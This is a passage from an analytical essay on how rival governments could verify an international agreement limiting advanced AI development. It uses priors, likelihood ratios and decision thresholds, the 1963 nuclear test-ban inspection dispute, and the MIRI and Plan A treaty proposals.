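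| | Detection 20% | Detection 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 80% | 76.2% | 28.6% |
| Prior 10% | 8.2% | 1.1% |

MIRI's answer is mostly about detection. Inspectors would trace existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and check what declared data centers were doing. MIRI expects this to locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. If the critic accepted all of this, the 76% would drop to 29%, which would still be too high for most governments.

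MIRI also acknowledges that some chips would go unmonitored. The post's author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. State A's cluster of 50,000 would fall within that range. MIRI claims that a project using the leftover chips probably couldn't build superintelligence, while the critic may be asking whether China would have a secret project at all. Because these are different questions, the two could agree on every fact and still give different probabilities.

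The critic's doubts about detection are better founded for research. MIRI's draft would ban work that makes AI more capable, and the post cites an early study in which about two thirds of recent advances in algorithms needed less computing power than 16 H100s. A search for large clusters would miss nearly all such work. MIRI suggests placing auditors inside the organisations that used to do it and watching the few hundred researchers who matter most. It concedes that it has not yet settled how to define the banned research or verify the ban.

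MIRI's discussion of enforcement includes an argument against the high prior. MIRI assumes that leaders would sign only after becoming convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone. It argues that such leaders would credibly threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of anyone who cheated. They would presumably also be afraid to build superintelligence themselves.

The critic probably has today's leaders in mind. Suppose China would have a 50% chance of cheating if it signed an agreement to gain an advantage, and a 5% chance if it signed out of fear of AI. Someone who thinks advantage is nine times as likely as fear to be the motive gets a prior of 45.5%, while someone who thinks fear is nine times as likely gets 9.5%. Much of the disagreement about China's character could then be about the circumstances in which it would sign, which would be easier to judge once negotiations had begun.

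As for "always", China has made too few promises comparable to a limit on AI training to support the word.

The critic should also say in advance what a clean inspection would mean. Inspections are pointless for a critic who would treat an undeclared cluster as proof that China cheats and a clean result as proof that it hides things well. Suspicion of a clean result is reasonable, though, when outside evidence indicates that there is something to declare. Outside estimates put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in the hundreds of thousands, so a Chinese declaration that included hardly any of them would not be believable. A declaration that included many of them should reassure the critic a little.

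### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could make the same objection about the United States. American talk of a Manhattan Project for AI gives grounds for a high prior, and the large American chip stock gives grounds for a low detection probability. If the United States holds 80% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 50,000 would be about 0.3% of American chips, compared with 2.5% of China's. An accounting error could therefore hide the cluster far more easily in the United States.

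The Cold War is a precedent for such mutual suspicion. Garthoff writes that the surviving evidence, though incomplete, suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how warlike and strong the West was. Each side assumed in its estimates that the other would start the war.

Suppose Washington and Beijing each hold the suspicious observer's view of the other, with a prior of 50% and a 30% chance that a search would detect a program if one existed. Both search and find nothing, which lowers each one's estimate only to 41%. Each government knows that it has no program, so the other's continued suspicion may look like a pretext. With State A's invented costs and gains, fear of a rival's program was enough on its own to make cheating worthwhile at 16%, and both governments are still well above that threshold.

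Either government might then start a program as insurance, which would make the other's high prior correct. Garthoff complains that American analysts hardly ever considered this kind of feedback. They treated Soviet intentions as fixed and did not ask how far American forces and fears were shaping them.

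## What can states do when they cannot agree on the prior?

Two governments can disagree about how likely State A is to have a hidden program and still run an agreement together. They may be able to agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, or on what to do about it.

### Publishing the likelihood ratio

An inspectorate can publish the likelihood ratio of its search result and leave each government to apply that ratio to its own prior odds. The inspectorate then doesn't have to say how likely a program is. Many forensic laboratories report DNA matches this way, because weighing the other evidence is the court's job.

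Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a secret cluster in State A if one existed, and they found nothing, so they publish a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Governments that had put the probability of a cluster at 5%, 20% and 60% would lower it to 0.5%, 2.4% and 13%. The inspectorate has given no opinion about State A's honesty, which avoids part of Russia's complaint about the IAEA's state-level approach.

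The ratio has to refer to a precise hypothesis. If the search had a 20% chance of finding a cluster of 1,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% chance of finding a larger one, finding nothing gives ratios of 0.8 and 0.1. The ratio for "any cluster above 1,000" depends on how likely a government thinks each size is. It is 0.57 if the government thinks small clusters are twice as likely as large ones, and 0.33 if it thinks large ones are twice as likely. Inspectors should therefore publish a separate ratio for each size, and preferably for each way of hiding a cluster.

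This approach fails when governments dispute the detection probability, d. A government with a prior of 20% ends at 2.4% if it believes d was 90%, but at 11% if it believes d was 50%. If the inspectorate published a likelihood ratio of 0.1, it would be endorsing the 90% estimate.

Daley describes such a dispute from the Cold War, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favored a cheating state. Supporters stressed how hard muffling a test would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

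He proposes that the parties test their methods together before they settle into negotiating positions. They would agree in advance on which kinds of evasion to test, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it, and report ranges of uncertainty. For sensitive methods, a panel that both sides trust could keep the details secret and release only the conclusions.

In one such test, a team would hide practice clusters for inspectors to find. If the inspectors found ten out of ten, Laplace's rule would put the chance of missing the next one at 1 in 12, which supports a ratio of about 0.08. To support a ratio of 0.01, they would have to find 98 out of 98. Even then, the team hiding the clusters would probably lack State A's money and years of preparation, so the results would overstate the inspectors' ability to find a real program.

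### Working backwards from the decision

A government can also start from the decision it has to make. Let t be the posterior at which it would act against State A. After a null search, its posterior reaches t only if its prior was at least:

break-even prior = t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − d)]

Suppose a government acts against State A only if it still thinks a clandestine program is at least 5% likely (t) after a search finds nothing. The break-even prior is then about 34% if the search had a 90% chance of detecting a program (d), and 9.5% if it had a 50% chance. Governments with priors of 8% and 30% would both leave State A alone after the 90% search. After the 50% search, the government with the 30% prior would act and the other would not.

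The threshold t follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the cost of acting against an innocent state, such as lost trade or a ruined agreement. Let M be the harm that acting would prevent if the program exists. Acting is worthwhile when:

posterior × M > (1 − posterior) × W

This gives t = W / (W + M). A threshold of 5% therefore means that missing a program is 19 times as bad as making a false accusation.

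Milder actions have lower thresholds because they do less damage when they are wrong. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. The cost ratios in the table are invented.

| Action | M divided by W | t | Break-even prior if d = 50% | Break-even prior if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand extra inspections | 99 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
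| Suspend market access | 19 | 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| Leave the agreement | 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| Attack State A's data centers | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% |

If a search with a detection probability d of 90% finds nothing, a government whose prior was 12% and one whose prior was 30% would both demand extra inspections but no stronger measures. They can therefore vote for the same response without settling whose prior for State A is right.

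Negotiators can also use the formula to work out how good a search must be to satisfy the most suspicious member. If t is 5%, a government with a prior of 50% needs a search with d of about 95%, and one with a prior of 80% needs a d of about 99%.

Separating consequences from probabilities is useful in itself. The analysts who leaned towards the worst case during the missile gap could instead have lowered t and left their estimates unchanged.

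Governments may disagree about how harmful each mistake would be as much as about the prior, which weakens this approach. A government that thinks a hidden program could bring permanent dominance might put the harm from missing one (M) at 999 times the harm from acting wrongly (W). Its threshold is then 0.1%, so even after a search with a 90% chance of detecting a program (d) finds nothing, it would act on any prior above 1%. Those who think cheating is most likely will often also expect the most harm from it, so the two disagreements can add up.

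The decision to act also depends on how quickly the verifier can respond. If State A could train its model and copy it before anyone responded, acting would prevent little of the harm. M would be smaller and t higher, so a slow verifier has less reason to act on the same probability than a fast one.

A government can also abuse a known threshold. If it wants sanctions for some other reason, it can claim a prior just above the threshold, and nobody can prove that its real estimate is lower.

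### Settling the tests before the search

Before inspections begin, each government could commit to a published prior and a list of the findings that would change it, and by how much. The governments would also agree in advance on the number and kind of inspections.

A government that publishes the list must commit to how it will respond to reassuring evidence as well as incriminating evidence. For example, a government that expects obstruction from 90% of cheating states and 60% of honest ones must also expect cooperation from 10% of cheating states and 40% of honest ones. If its prior probability that a state is cheating is 10%, it must then lower that to 2.7% when the state cooperates.

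Daley lists questions that the parties to an AI agreement would have to answer. How large an undeclared training run must inspectors be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly? How should they add up the parts of a run spread over several sites? He expects some later challenges to expose real defects, and others to be attempts to end the agreement, disguised as engineering requirements. If the parties have written down their answers, an opponent will find it harder to treat each newly imagined evasion as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

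Governments may misstate their priors when they publish them, though. A government that wants more inspections has a reason to exaggerate its suspicion, and few leaders would say publicly that there is a 40% chance a treaty partner is cheating. Governments could give the inspectorate a confidential range instead, but then the public couldn't hold them to it.

Tests fixed in advance also help a state that wants to cheat. If inspectors promise to check every building that draws more than 10 megawatts, State A will use buildings that draw less. It is safer to fix the number of visits and let the inspectors choose the sites at short notice. Inspectors may also find something that isn't on anybody's list, and governments will have to argue about it afterwards.

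### Three inspections or seven?

The nuclear test ban talks that opened in Geneva in 1958 came close to an agreement but then stalled over the number of inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy.

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) reports that the United States lowered its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven, while the Soviet Union refused to allow more than three. Washington argued that a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, which explains why it wanted inspections but not why it wanted seven. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many they needed.

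Kennedy and Khrushchev said they shared an aim. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) saw no difference between their views on the need to eliminate war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American and Soviet officials then met ten times in January, but they did not resolve their disagreement.

In April the United States and Britain offered a single total of inspections instead of a yearly quota. Reporters believed the total was 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to that month's newspaper article *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his own offer.

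There was also confusion about what Washington had already offered. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the American ambassador in Moscow had instructions to say, if the question arose, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections.

A simple calculation shows how much the number mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 70 suspicious tremors a year, and that five of them would be nuclear tests if it was cheating. Suppose also that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site.

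| Visits a year | Chance of catching at least one test | A prior of 10% becomes | Break-even prior if t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 42% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 55% | 4.8% | 10.4% |

Only a government with a prior between 6.2% and 8.3% would act after three clean visits but not after seven. A much more suspicious government would find even seven visits inadequate.

A lump sum of inspections could have worked better than an annual quota if the West could choose when to use them. Inspectors could have saved visits for a suspicious year. Ten visits in that year would have had a 55% chance of catching a test, compared with 26% for four.

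Better instruments could have done more than extra visits. If seismographs had cut the suspicious tremors from 70 to 20, with the same five tests among them, three visits would have had a 60% chance of catching at least one test, which is higher than the chance ten visits had with 70 tremors. This supports The Harvard Crimson's view that recent advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

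In Daley's reading, three and seven each reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither number came from a technical expert. The technology affected the range under discussion but did not require either government to stop where it did. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

The same calculation applies to inspectors in State A. If 200 buildings could hold the cluster and one of them does, visiting seven at random gives a 3.5% chance of finding it. If chip and electricity records narrow the list to ten buildings, the chance is 70%. Arguing over the number of visits is therefore premature until the parties know how far their records can narrow the list.

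Joint technical work can prepare for that. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for a schedule that long. He suggests short rounds of testing that the parties can revise, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

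### Designing an agreement that survives cheating

Finally, states can assume that the other side is cheating and ask whether the agreement is still worth having. Plan A takes this approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, its deal is supposed to benefit each country even if the other tries as hard as it can to defect.

The designers of an agreement can set the prior at 100%, which means assuming that State A has a hidden program. They then estimate how many chips a competent cheat could hide, and compare the hidden project's speed with that of the monitored ones. If the hidden project is slow enough, the agreement can achieve its purpose first. Governments then need to agree on how large State A's program could be, but not on whether it exists.

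The central number is how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. In a list of suggested further work on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes the runaway phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it would be about three times slower. The difference matters a great deal, although he was speaking loosely.

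In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the scenario's team estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a company might take about a year, or a few months, to get from fully automated AI research to superintelligence. The table uses one year and assumes that each further tenfold cut in computing power slows the work by the same factor. It also assumes that the hidden project starts with fully automated research, which favors the project.

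| Slowdown from each tenfold cut | Time needed with a thirtieth of the computing | Share of a leading company's computing that would take ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 years | 0.8% |
| 3.5 times | 6 years | 1.5% |
| 6 times | 14 years | 5.2% |
| 8 times | 22 years | 7.8% |

Plan A's delay lasts ten years. At the written estimate of six times, a project with a thirtieth of the computing (3.3%) would finish too late. At three times, it would finish halfway through the decade, and the verifier would have to show that State A was hiding no more than 0.8%. *Plan A* acknowledges in its list of further work that much depends on this estimate, and says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

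The prior still affects how worried each government is, but less than before. In its reply, the team estimated a roughly 10% chance that such a covert project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. A government certain that State A is cheating faces a risk of about 10%, and one with a prior of 10% faces a risk of about 1%. If both can accept a 10% risk, they can sign the same agreement.

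That 10% may be wrong. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer who largely endorses the plan objects that the case against covert projects depends heavily on "plausible, but uncertain guesses" about how much computing power such projects would need.

A much more efficient algorithm would undermine those guesses. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant imagined both governments learning of an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Each could then use it without the other knowing, and the deal would hold only if both were frightened enough of the result to refrain. The team replied to a similar worry that large jumps of this kind, made with far less computing than usual, have a low base rate. For example, people have long thought about brain-like designs without making them work. The dispute is then about the base rate of scientific breakthroughs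 instead of the base rate of cheating, and choosing a reference class is no easier.

Even without a breakthrough, the design will eventually stop working, because chips and algorithms improve every year. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, since anybody could be hiding the few machines required.

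Comparing speeds also stops working when the monitored projects pause, as they do in the scenario in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. A hidden project could catch up during the pause. By then, the scenario relies partly on lie detectors to expose cheating. The same reviewer gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time.

The strictest draft treaty, MIRI's, would halt the development of superhuman AI, so even a slow hidden project could get ahead. MIRI therefore tries to make detection very likely. In April 2026 it extended the treaty's registration rule to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on scattered machines and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could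 inform on the project. But a government could dispute this estimate of detection just as it could dispute a ratio published by an inspectorate.

A hidden program can also do harm without reaching superintelligence. *Plan A* leaves for further work whether the two countries should limit AI weapons. With limits, a country could gain a military advantage by secretly developing those weapons, but without them the two may enter an arms race. An agreement could therefore pass the test on superintelligence and still leave a government exposed to a smaller program that it had allowed for.

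An agreement that can survive cheating may still not survive suspicion of cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the scenario's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. That is almost five times the team's estimate of the chance that a covert project succeeds. A legislature that believes the other side is cheating may vote to leave, even if its experts explain that the cheating is too small to matter.
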